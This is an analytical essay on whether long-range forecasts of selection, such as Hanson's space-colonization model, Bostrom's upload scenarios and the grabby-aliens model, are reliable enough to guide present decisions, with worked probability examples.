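# Whether forecasts of far-future selection are reliable enough to act on

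## What a forecast of far-future selection claims, and the objection to acting on it

Selection is the process by which types that persist, copy themselves or spread more come to make up more of a population. Biologists use it mainly to explain the past, but a small number of economists and philosophers also argue that competition over thousands or even billions of years will decide what kinds of agents fill the future and what those agents value. A forecast of far-future selection is a claim that selection over such periods will favour agents with certain traits or values. Some forecasters think governments and philanthropists should take these forecasts into account now. Their critics think the forecasts rest on models too speculative to guide anybody.

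The best-known forecast is about space settlement. Suppose humanity's descendants, or machines they build, start travelling to other stars and have different goals. Some settle at a star and use its resources for comfort, art or study, while others use nearly all of them to build more ships. The ship-builders reach the next empty stars first and found colonies that mostly share their priorities, and those colonies repeat the process. Given enough rounds, settlers who care only about expanding end up holding most of the settled universe, even if nobody plans or wants this.

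Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) gave the argument a mathematical form. Hanson, an economist, was writing about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and he wanted economic theory to replace astronomers' intuitions about what an advanced civilization would choose to do. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for any future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. It borrows one extreme example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds lose consciousness because consciousness does not help them compete. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the same logic to AI systems, though Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, do not find the argument compelling as it stands. In 2026 HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, publicised a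 similar warning from scientists who fear that AI able to evolve could replace or dominate humans.

### The three conditions for selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) sets out three conditions that selection requires. Members of a population must differ in their traits (variation), those differences must lead them to survive or reproduce at different rates in a given environment, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in those traits (inheritance). While all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population will change.

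Lewontin, a biologist, pointed out how little selection assumes. Offspring can come to resemble their parents through culture as well as genes, and the members of the population need not be alive. He described test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues gave bare RNA molecules a copying enzyme, and the molecules evolved. With a chemical present that hindered copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original needed 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Because such advantages depend on the environment, fitness, the average rate at which a type persists and multiplies, always means fitness in a particular environment. A forecaster who is wrong about the future environment may well be wrong about which type will win.

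Selection doesn't even require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 21, and that they start out equally common. After a day the faster strain has gone through 72 divisions and the slower one about 68.6, so the faster outnumbers the slower by 2^3.4, or nearly 11 to 1. After a week, if the broth lasts, the ratio is 2^24, about 17 million to 1. Selection is tempting as a forecasting tool because, given enough time, a slight advantage determines which type predominates.

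Firms can also meet the three conditions. In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, Klepper (2009) traced the origins of the 725 firms that began making cars in the United States between 1895 and 1966. The number of firms peaked at 272 in 1909 and had fallen to 9 by 1941, while the industry's output grew enormously. The firms varied in competence. They also reproduced, in a sense, when people left them to found new car companies, which Klepper calls spinoffs. Better firms had more spinoffs, and the spinoffs of better firms performed better. Olds Motor Works, which in 1901 became the first carmaker in the Detroit area, had the most spinoffs, including three of the industry's leaders. By 1910, Detroit-area firms held 65% of the market.

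The conditions leave much open, though. None of the first 69 carmakers set up in the Detroit area, so an economist in 1900 who understood selection perfectly might have predicted that most carmakers would fail, but would have had no reason to predict that the industry would center on Detroit.

Forecasters can also easily be wrong about which trait selection favours. Many economic models assume that competition removes the least productive businesses. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, could test this because they had both prices and physical quantities for plants making eleven simple products, including bread, concrete and block ice. Less productive plants did close more often. But a plant's survival depends on its profit, and they estimated that demand for a plant's products affected its survival more than its efficiency did. Similarly,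 someone who forecasts that the fastest settlers will win has picked one trait when others might matter, such as skill at defence or at cooperating with neighbours.

In 1970, Lewontin himself complained that biologists had accepted selection among whole populations, species and communities with almost no direct evidence for it. The same caution applies to anyone who moves from "this could evolve" to "this will evolve". In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that selection among space settlers requires enough stability of personality from one generation of colonies to the next, enough generations, and enough variation among the colonists. Any of these conditions could fail. In his example, if a central government held every colonist to one standard personality for a million years, there would be no variation for selection to work on.

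### The objection

Critics usually aim this objection at longtermism, roughly the view that in a large class of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. They argue that the far-future effects of our actions may be nearly impossible to predict, so we should base our decisions mostly on near-term considerations. Tarsney builds models to test this argument in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The objection also applies to forecasts of far-future selection.

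1. Nobody can test models of selection over thousands or millions of years against what actually happens. (Empirical.)
2. The inputs to these models, such as what future agents will want and what their technology will cost, are guesses. (Empirical.)
3. Errors in the models and their inputs compound as the forecast reaches further ahead. (Empirical, with some mathematics.)
4. Nobody should let a forecast with these faults guide a present choice. (A claim about how to decide.)
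5. So forecasts of far-future selection should not guide present choices. (The conclusion, also about how to decide.)

The objection that these forecasts cannot be tested has considerable support. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad notes that only a few studies have checked forecasts even 20 to 30 years ahead, with mixed results, and he knows of none for centuries or millennia outside narrow scientific fields. Very few economists or risk analysts will forecast that far ahead. But the objection is slightly overstated, because some consequences of a model can be checked even if its prediction for a million years from now cannot. Hanson's 1998 paper lists what astronomers should find if a wave of alien settlement had already passed this way, including lone untouched stars in large quiet regions and a shortage of the resources that would support the fastest growth.

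Hanson's 1998 paper opens by admitting that attempts to model interstellar colonization "may seem hopelessly compromised" by uncertainty about technology and preferences. He replies that selection reduces the number of guesses needed, because if only the fastest colonists remain at the front, it no longer matters what most colonists want. But others have reasoned from selection to a different forecast. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that finite resources and the vast distances between stars would eliminate every civilization that could not give up material growth, leaving a galaxy of stable and highly ethical ones. The two forecasts differ in a guess about which obstacle does the selecting, and nobody has observed a civilization facing either one.

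The claim that errors compound is only half true for selection. In the broth example, if the forecaster has correctly identified the faster strain, the prediction becomes safer with time, because luck could put either strain ahead after an hour, but after a week the faster one will be far ahead. Hanson relies on something like this. He thinks that innovation makes it hard to see even a few doublings of the economy ahead, and that the only way to see a million years ahead is to assume that technology will long since have reached physical limits. But if the forecaster mismeasured the strains, and the one that seemed to need 21 minutes really needs 19, that strain wins by just as large a margin, and a longer forecast is more wrong.

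Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, applies compounding to the effects of actions rather than to forecasts of selection. He argues that even if we could justifiably guess that an action is more likely to do good than harm a billion years from now, the odds of its doing good would be negligible, because probabilities compound over that time. Someone could therefore be fairly sure that the fastest settlers will win but have no idea whether anything done this century would change the result.

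No observation could establish that a forecast with these faults should not guide present choices. A person could accept everything the critics say about testing, guesswork and error and still think the forecast should have some influence on those choices.

### Truth, confidence and relevance to a decision

Much of the debate conflates three questions: whether the forecast is true, how confident we should be in it, and whether it should change a decision someone faces now.

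The claim that expanders will hold most of the settled universe goes further than Hanson's 2008 chapter. In the chapter, the fastest settlers dominate the leading edge of the expanding wave of settlement. The regions behind it go to whichever colonists happened to stay put, and Hanson calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary". Most of the settled volume would eventually lie far behind the edge, so the claim about the edge could be true even if expanders don't hold most of the settled universe. Neither claim implies that the outcome would be good or bad. Hanson declines to praise or condemn the world he describes, and offers it only as his best guess.

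Hanson estimated at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years, which he considered very good for a forecast that far ahead. But having low confidence in a forecast is not the same as being confident that it is wrong. Assadi calls these scenarios "admittedly highly speculative" but argues that dismissing them also takes strong beliefs. Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If each has an even chance of arising when the ones before it have not, there is a one in eight chance that none arises. To bring that down to one in a thousand, a person has to be 90% sure of each. These probabilities are made up, and the argument assumes that nothing else would stop competition, but it does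 show that a confident sceptic needs strong beliefs about the future.

Whether a forecast should change a decision depends on the options and their costs. A forecast too weak to believe may still justify a cheap precaution. Since the 1990s the Space Guard Survey, a group of projects that the US Congress funded to track dangerous asteroids and comets, has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, for $70 million. An asteroid of that size hits Earth about once every 600,000 years. Members of Congress could think the money well spent without believing that an impact was coming, and Thorstad, who doubts most arguments from the far future, accepts that such an argument may succeed here. The comparison gives only limited support to acting on forecasts of selection, because scientists could estimate the odds of an asteroid impact from evidence, and nobody has comparable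 evidence about the values of future settlers.

A well-supported forecast, however, may change nothing. Astronomers are sure that the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, but that is no reason to change next year's budget. The spread of farming is a closer parallel. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although Assadi notes that early farmers had worse diets and more disease. A forager who correctly predicted this could have done nothing about it, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate all of humanity.

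Acting on a mistaken forecast can also do harm. In an essay for Nautilus, the philosopher Torres argued, partly from evolutionary biology, that colonizing space could make human annihilation more likely, which would be a reason to hold back. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, raises the concern that people will take such arguments too seriously and so delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Assadi sees a similar problem with trying to halt competition itself, since the attempt may be hopeless and may bring serious risks of its own.

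### Three responses

A person can act on a forecast of far-future selection, give it low weight, or exclude it. Acting on it means treating it as a reason to do something now. The case for haste comes from Hanson's point that once enough colonists of different kinds are moving away fast enough, nobody behind them can hold them back, so any coordination would have to happen before then. Giving it low weight means letting it shift a decision a little. Thorstad's reasoning favours this, since a forecast built on sparse data is a noisy signal, and noisier signals should move people less from their starting views.

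One reason to exclude the forecast from the decision altogether is cluelessness, which means being unable to say, even in expectation, whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad. Thorstad reports a similar practice among risk analysts who advise on very long-term risks. They increasingly list the possibilities and plan for them without estimating how likely they are.

Giving a far-future forecast a low weight can lead to the opposite decision from excluding it. The estimates Thorstad cites for the expected number of future lives start at 10^13. A one in a million chance of saving that many equals ten million lives saved in expectation, which would outweigh most of what a government might do with the same money this year. Excluding the forecast removes that benefit from the comparison. Critics who want these forecasts kept out of present decisions therefore have to do more than show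 that the forecasts are probably wrong.

Checking a forecast of far-future selection involves writing it out as a chain of assumptions, seeing whether a different model gives a different answer, estimating how strong the selection would be, looking at the record of similar forecasts, and searching for near-term observations that bear on it. These checks should come before giving the forecast a weight or, where nobody can defend a probability, working out how to decide without one.

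## Writing the forecast out as a chain of assumptions

A forecast such as "expanders will end up with the universe" is too vague to check. Before arguing about whether it is true, a reader should write down the population in which selection would happen, the trait that would spread, what counts as fitness, how long the process needs, and every condition that has to hold along the way. Often one of these is missing, or the argument supports a narrower claim than the original forecast.

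### Seeds, oases and the leading edge

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* is a good practice case because Hanson states most of his assumptions openly. He treats space as almost empty apart from "oases", places such as stars where usable resources collect. A colony at an oasis grows, then uses its accumulated resources to launch "seeds", craft that can each start a new colony. Most seeds are lost on the way because they break down or hit dust. A seed that reaches an empty oasis grows there and launches seeds of its own. The colonists decide how long to grow before launching, how fast and how far to send the seeds, and how well to shield them.

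Hanson works out how colonists at the leading edge must behave by asking what kind of edge could last. If each colony at the edge had, on average, two surviving successors, one line of colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther and still keep its numbers up. That line would pull ahead and become the new edge. The edge is stable only when no line can do this any more, which happens when colonists maximize the distance they cover per generation divided by the time a generation takes, while each colony still leaves at least one surviving successor.

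Colonists at a lasting edge choose x, the distance from a colony to its successor, and T, the time between one landing and the next, to maximize x/T subject to G ≥ 1. G is the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver. It equals the colony's resources at launch divided by the resources each seed requires, divided again by the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. Colonists give up any surplus successors for more speed, so G at the edge is exactly 1. The condition has no term for what colonists enjoy or believe.

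### The entries for Hanson's forecast

The population here is the colonies descended from one starting point, and the forecast is firmest for those at the edge. The trait is a colonization strategy, meaning the choices about waiting, speed, distance and shielding, together with whatever values lead colonists to make them. Fitness is a line's ability to keep up its numbers while moving outward as fast as the wave does. Five conditions have to hold:

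1. Nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled oases, so the first seed to land gets the place.
2. Colonists' values vary, or can change, enough for some of them to favor speed.
3. Colonies are independent enough to act on their own values.
4. The wave has been spreading long enough for selection to finish its work at the edge.
5. The starting points of different waves lie far enough apart that one wave does not run into another first.

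Hanson's 1998 paper specifies the time only as "long enough", with no number of years or generations, so nobody could ever show that the forecast was running late. Hanson's 2008 chapter gives a figure of a million years and assumes that humanity's descendants can send seeds to nearby stars within half that time.

The chapter also states conditions that are easy to miss in the mathematics. Nearly everyone must have the same unchanging technology, seizing an occupied oasis must not be worth the resources it takes, and neighboring oases must gain little from pooling their efforts. The last condition conflicts with experience. Hanson acknowledges that in recent times economies of scale have let people living well behind a frontier compete effectively with people on it, and says he is assuming such economies away.

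Some of the model's assumptions are only simplifications. In the 1998 paper, Hanson first assumes that all oases are identical and ignores chance variation in where and when seeds land. He then relaxes both simplifications, and most of his results still hold. A reader listing the conditions can leave out such assumptions, because the forecast doesn't depend on them.

### A worked example

Suppose that resources at an oasis grow 10% a year, compounded continuously, and that one unit of resources makes one seed. Seeds fly at half the speed of light, and the share that survive the flight falls by a factor of e, about 2.72, every 10 light years. To place one successor 10 light years away, a colony must launch 2.72 seeds on average, so it must first grow to 2.72 times its starting size. That growth takes 10 years and the flight takes another 20, so the wave covers 10 light years every 30 years,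 a third of light speed.

Suppose that another group of colonists has the same technology but spends half its growth on other things, such as music. Its resources grow 5% a year, so it needs 20 years to grow and 20 to fly, and it moves at a quarter of light speed. After 30,000 years the first group has gone 10,000 light years and the second has gone 7,500, so only the first group is at the edge.

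The general rule is 1/w = 1/v + m/g, where w is the speed of the wave, v the speed of the seeds, m the rate of loss per light year, and g the growth rate. Hanson derives the same relation for a wave that has settled into a steady shape, with g measured when the seeds leave and m when they land. In the example, 1/w is 2 + 1 = 3 for the first group and 2 + 2 = 4 for the music lovers.

The answer is sensitive to the growth rate. If resources grow 100% a year, the first group needs one year to grow and 20 to fly, and the music lovers need two years and 20. The gap in speed shrinks from 25% to about 5%, because both groups now spend nearly all their time flying, and they fly equally fast. The music lovers still fall behind, by about 650 light years after 30,000 years. The direction of selection is the same, but a forecaster who knew only the direction would know little about how thoroughly one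 type replaces the other. The music lovers would not fall behind at all if they put off the music until the race was over.

The size of the gap affects what Hanson calls perhaps the most serious weakness in his paper, which is that he barely considers slower waves. These could follow the first wave and live on slow-growing resources that it left behind. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a second wave from the same origin moving at 79% of the first one's speed would reach about half its volume. Hanson thinks predictions that ignore slower waves might remain reasonable if those waves move well below that speed. In the first version of the example, the music lovers move at 75% of the leaders' speed and reach 42% of the volume. With 100% growth they move at 95% and reach 87% of it, so a forecaster could hardly ignore them.

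The example is simpler than Hanson's model because it assumes constant growth and constant losses. Under these assumptions, the length of a hop doesn't affect the speed. A 100-light-year hop takes 100 years of growth and 200 years of flight, which gives the same speed. Constant losses also imply that seeds behind the edge would always do better to fly on than to land where it is crowded, so none would ever land, which is absurd. In Hanson's model, growth slows as an oasis runs down and losses mount faster toward the end of a flight, and these changes determine how long colonists wait and how far they go.

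### What Hanson predicts

Several of the predictions concern the edge. On average, only one of all the seeds launched from an oasis there survives to found a colony. Toughness matters a great deal. If the risk per light year is constant, a trillion ordinary seeds do only as well as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. Colonists do not launch until growth at their oasis has started to slow. If the earliest colonists behave like those at the edge, humanity's descendants will not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has so far tended to speed up, is slowing down.

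The prediction for everywhere else is much less stable. In the 1998 paper, colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' values, so they rush after the edge and leave few people behind them. Hanson compares the result to a forest after a wildfire. He also expects astronomers to be able to find a "wall" of fresh settlement at some distance if such a wave has already passed. The 2008 chapter adds colonists who stay put. Diverting a tiny fraction of resources to them barely reduces a lineage's chances at the edge, and they turn the regions behind it from empty to "lively and full". This small change to the assumptions reverses the prediction for most of the universe but leaves the prediction for the edge unchanged.

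Biologists have tested the assumption about the edge on living things, and they call the process spatial sorting. The individuals that travel farthest gather at the front of an expanding population and breed with each other. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread across identical experimental landscapes and disrupted the sorting in some populations. After ten generations, the undisrupted populations had spread 8.9% farther than the disrupted ones. Field evidence is mostly less direct. According to *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, most field studies have measured how fast whole populations spread, or traits that plausibly help animals travel.

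The beetle results support the step from "travellers differ" to "the edge fills with fast travellers", but they have no bearing on whether star colonies will be independent or have varied values. The results also give a forecaster some reason for caution. Selection at the edge made the beetles faster on average, but it also made the spread of the sorted populations 41 times more variable, so any single invasion was harder to predict.

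### Bostrom's conditional warning

Evolution has so far produced more and more complex and capable creatures, but Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that this is weak evidence that it will go on leading somewhere good. He calls the opposing view Panglossian. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, any creatures able to think about the question would still live on one of the others and would look back on a long run of success. Even if past progress was no accident, nothing guarantees that it will continue.

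He then describes two ways in which competition could produce complex, intelligent life and still destroy what people value. The first involves uploads, human minds scanned and run on computers. Uploads that want to get ahead hire specialized modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and eventually their deciding. Those that prefer to do these things themselves lose ground to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In the second scenario, the workers are conscious, but the fittest way of life is constant dull labor, and love, games, art and friendship become rare or disappear.

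One objection is that dancing, jokes and poetry have survived competition so far and might continue to, perhaps because they advertise health or skill in a way that is hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that we can count on this, because uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, with no mates to impress, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. A hard-to-fake display might also have no value in itself, as he thinks may be true of fashion and macho posturing.

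The same entries fit Bostrom's argument. The population is uploads and other advanced minds, and the traits are consciousness and a taste for leisure. Fitness is mostly economic productivity and the rate of copying. The time could be short, since a population of uploads might double in days. The conditions are that uploading works, that unconscious or joyless workers really are more productive, and that nobody coordinates to stop them. Bostrom does not give the whole chain a probability. He writes that his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", and that there is no strong reason for or against assuming that the fitness landscape, the pattern of which traits do well, is unfavorable.

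A conditional warning of this kind needs less evidence than a prediction. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that conscious minds would lose out if the landscape were unfavorable, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. The reader can then be 90% confident in the warning, but only 18% confident in the prediction that conscious minds will lose out in this way. Raising the 18% would require evidence about the landscape itself. Bostrom needs even less evidence for his immediate aim, which is to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good. He only has to describe a bad outcome that nobody can rule out. Climate scientists make a similar distinction. In the *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, a scenario is a plausible description of the future based on a consistent set of assumptions, and scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts".

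The weaker claim supports fewer conclusions. Someone deciding whether to act on Bostrom's warning still has to judge how likely the bad landscape is, just as a driver warned that cars will skid if the bridge is icy has to judge whether there is ice. Bostrom also draws a much stronger conclusion. He argues that if the default course is bad, the only way out is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, such as a world government or a stable alliance. He thinks a single country that taxed outsourcing to protect conscious minds would lose ground to countries that did not. Because his conclusion rules out every alternative to a singleton, it needs strong evidence.

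The dispute depends largely on what losing ground would mean. If defense takes few resources, as Hanson assumes for settled oases, a protective country could keep what it has even while its share of the total shrinks. Bostrom distinguishes this from dying out but counts it as a disaster too, because the competitors would use up resources that might have gone to better lives. The case for a singleton is therefore weaker for readers who care mainly that conscious minds survive than for readers who care how much of the universe those minds hold. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime permanent, and he treats which policies to promote now as a separate question.

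### Multiplying the conditions

Writing out the conditions lets a reader estimate how likely they are to all hold. If they are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't affect the probability of the others, their probabilities multiply. Five conditions with a probability of 80% each have a 33% chance (0.8^5) of all holding, and at 50% each the chance is 3%. A person can therefore think each step in an argument is more likely than not and still have good reason to think the conclusion is probably false.

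Conditions are seldom independent, though. The general rule is to multiply the probability of the first condition by the probability of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. Without knowing how the conditions are related, we can infer very little from their individual probabilities about the chance that all of them hold. Five conditions at 80% each could all hold as much as 80% of the time, if they always fail together, or never, if each fails in a different fifth of cases.

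In Hanson's list, the conditions on property rights, varied values and independent colonies all depend heavily on whether a strong central authority arises before settlers scatter. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such an authority is 50%, and that each of the three conditions has a 95% chance of holding without it and a 5% chance with it. Each condition then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The chance that all three hold is actually about 43%, because they tend to hold or fail together. If the remaining two conditions, on time and distance, are independent and also have a 50% chance each, the whole chain has a probability of about 11%, rather than the 3% that comes from multiplying all five.

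Dependence between assumptions can also lower the probability that they all hold. Hanson's forecast requires interstellar travel to be easy enough for colonies to spread but hard enough that nobody finds it worthwhile to invade an occupied oasis. Evidence that travel is easy makes the first condition more likely and the second less likely. Similarly, if colonists wait until growth at home slows, as Hanson predicts, there is more time for a government to form that could hold them all to one set of values.

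Forecasters can go wrong when they multiply the probabilities of successive stages, an error that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to get through and given each of them 50%. After Trump had passed four, the remaining two implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets had him at 74%. Yudkowsky thinks that people fail to imagine how much they would change their minds about the later stages if the earlier ones went well. He also thinks that they overlook other routes to the same result and assign middling probabilities, so that anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by listing enough stages.

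Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman for estimating in this way whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. I think Kaufman is only partly right, because the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct but people do apply it badly.

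Whoever writes the list partly decides how many conditions it has. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimates the risk by giving a probability to each premise of a long argument, warns that people may be reluctant to call any premise very likely, so that each added premise lowers the total. A simple check is to split one condition in two and see whether the total changes. If "colonies are independent" gets 80%, then "no government controls them" and "no shared creed controls them" should also multiply to 80%, which takes about 89% each. Hanson gives his own package of assumptions a probability of at least 5%. Five independent conditions at 55% each would yield about 5%, as would ten at 74%.

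A conclusion can also be true when some of the premises are false, so the product is a lower bound on the conclusion's probability. The more broadly the forecaster words the conclusion, the further its probability can lie above that bound. "The fastest colonists will hold the leading edge" could come true in few ways other than the one Hanson describes. "Competition will decide what the future values" could come true through Bostrom's uploads even if nobody ever leaves the solar system, so it deserves a higher probability, but it gives a decision-maker much less to act on.

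## Testing whether a different model gives a different answer

Writers who start from selection have forecast opposite futures, which is probably the most damaging fact a critic can raise against such forecasts. If the same reasoning leads to both a galaxy whose inhabitants peacefully stay home and one whose inhabitants expand relentlessly, it may add nothing to what each writer already believed. A reader can check this by finding the assumption on which the models differ.

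### Peaceful homebodies and relentless expanders

Papagiannis's forecast of a restrained galaxy depends on the assumption that moving resources between stars is unrealistic. *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* (Papagiannis, 1988) argues that each civilization therefore has to live on what its own star provides, and that to last one to ten million years it must keep growth in its use of matter and energy at practically zero. If the assumption holds, the arithmetic supports him. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and if that figure grew by 1% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years.

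In Hanson's 1998 model, nobody ships anything home, and growth continues at the edge through new colonies even though each star's resources are finite. So even if Papagiannis is right that hauling fuel across light years is never worthwhile, he could still be wrong about which civilizations prosper.

In a 1983 passage that Hanson quotes, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that violent, territorial civilizations do not long survive the invention of apocalyptic weapons. The only civilizations that last long enough to colonize much of the galaxy are therefore the ones least likely to do it aggressively. This selection acts on whole civilizations before they spread, while Hanson's acts on colonies after they have scattered, when one colony's self-destruction would not stop its neighbors. Both could happen in turn, since a peaceful species might leave home and then, over thousands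 of generations of independent colonies, lose its restraint at the edge of its expansion.

Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes another argument from Sagan and Newman. They argue that in a society of immortals, space travel is more dangerous than staying home, so selection weeds out anyone without a deep passion for long life and leaves a civilization committed to stasis. But they assume "no initial differential replication", meaning that nobody starts out having more offspring than anybody else. Hanson's forecast depends on that difference. In his model, a traveler who takes a deadly risk and leaves ten descendants does better than a cautious immortal who leaves none.

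More recently, Vallstrom (2024) took a different route from evolution to restraint in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (the puzzle of why we see no aliens if they ought to be common). Evolution often favors cooperators, who share when they have plenty and get help when they have nothing. Extra resources also bring less and less benefit, so old societies and advanced AIs might have no reason to fill galaxies. But the evidence for diminishing returns is mostly about how satisfied people are at different incomes, while selection at the edge depends on how many colonies a group founds. A lineage that stops expanding because more stars would bring it little satisfaction still falls behind one that continues.

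The number of generations matters too. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilization could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. It favors a model of long-range settlement with few generations and modest use of resources, in which competition might lead to different strategies.

So the objection only partly succeeds. These writers disagree because they start from different premises, and a sound method can give different answers to different questions. But nobody can yet check whether colonies will be cheap, whether weapons will kill off the violent, or how many generations a settlement wave will take, and the choice of premises largely determines the forecast.

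### Hanson's models and the quiet sky

Even models by the same author can differ. In Hanson's 1998 model, colonists who fall behind abandon their regions to rush after the edge of colonization, without stopping for slow projects that might leave large visible structures. On a mailing list that April, a correspondent objected that some colonists would mutate into squatters who stayed put. Hanson answered that this sounded plausible, but that he had not modeled it and it was unclear how much such colonists would mutate.

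The later model excludes abandoned regions. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes "grabby" civilizations. Such a civilization expands fast, lasts, keeps new ones from arising in the space it holds, and permanently changes how that space looks.

Under the 1998 model, therefore, Earth could be inside territory that a wave crossed long ago and the sky could still look ordinary. The 2021 model excludes this because it assumes the wave would have made changes we would notice. Hanson and colleagues defend this assumption by observing that expansions which harness resources usually alter their surroundings, but they call such tendencies "hardly iron laws of nature". The assumption also makes the model easier to test, which is a good reason for a scientist to adopt it but isn't evidence that it is true.

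### How the grabby civilizations model works

The model has three parameters: how often grabby civilizations arise, how fast they expand, and an exponent that describes how steeply their chance of arising increases with time.

The power comes from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Suppose the evolution of intelligent life requires n "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes them all within time T is then proportional to T^n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance.

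Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. When a planet completes the steps in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, so the length of one gap indicates how many there were. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years into it, which suggests about 12 steps. The remaining 1.1 billion years or so suggest about 4. They use a power of 6 in most of their calculations and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

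With powers like these, humanity looks surprisingly early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, and long-lived planets have by far the best chance of producing advanced life. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a civilization like ours can only arise before they do.

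"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates how often grabby civilizations arise by treating today's date as a typical date for one to begin. The paper argues that this works even if humanity never becomes grabby, just as someone on a strange planet can judge its gravity from how high they could jump, without actually jumping.

The estimate of expansion speed comes from the fact that we see no aliens. At a typical starting date, grabby civilizations would already hold a third to a half of the universe, and most of their regions visible to us would look far larger than the full moon. If they expanded slowly, we should see some of them. If they expanded at close to the speed of light, they would arrive soon after their light did, so they would already hold most of the places from which they could be seen. Under the model, speeds above half that of light are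 therefore more likely.

With a power of 6 and a speed of half light speed, first contact comes between 0.49 and 2.2 billion years from now in the middle half of simulated outcomes. With a power of 12 and three quarters of light speed, the range is 0.19 to 0.88 billion years. Hanson and colleagues summarize these results as 200 million to 2 billion years. That range reflects chance and uncertain parameters within the model, but not the possibility that the model is wrong.

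The 2021 model uses selection only as a reason to expect steady expansion. Hanson and colleagues argue that species, cultures and organizations on Earth tend to move into new territory when they can, and that repeated expansion favors behavior that encourages more of it. They don't calculate what grabby civilizations would value, so the model is much less useful for forecasting future values than its precise dates might suggest.

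They credit the physicist S. Jay Olson with taking a similar approach earlier. Olson's models use an expansion speed and an appearance rate that changes as Earthlike planets form. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates of human survival and travel speed*, a 2021 paper in this line, multiplies the rate at which civilizations reach humanity's stage by the chance that such a civilization goes on to expand, so it does not assume that every technological civilization expands. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson 2018) shows that we might see no civilizations beyond the Milky Way even if expanders had already filled a substantial fraction of the universe.

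### Friederich and Wenmackers's critique

In *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, Friederich and Wenmackers (2023) first object to the inference from humanity's early arrival because a future takeover of the galaxy cannot causally explain when humanity appeared. They then restate the argument more charitably as a claim about probabilities and compare it to the doomsday argument.

The doomsday argument starts from the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far. If only 200 billion people will ever live, a person picked at random has about an even chance of being among the first 100 billion. If 200 trillion will live, the chance is one in 2,000. Finding ourselves this early therefore seems to show that humanity will end soon, though most people suspect that something is wrong with the argument.

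The argument for grabby civilizations has the same form. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 civilizations like ours will ever arise if grabby ones impose a deadline, and a million if they don't. Humanity turns out to be among the first 1,000. That is certain if the forecast is right and has a one in 1,000 chance if it is wrong, so it is 1,000 times more probable if the forecast is right. This number is the likelihood ratio. A reader who gave the forecast a 10% chance beforehand should now give it 99%, while one who started at one in a million should give it only 0.1%.

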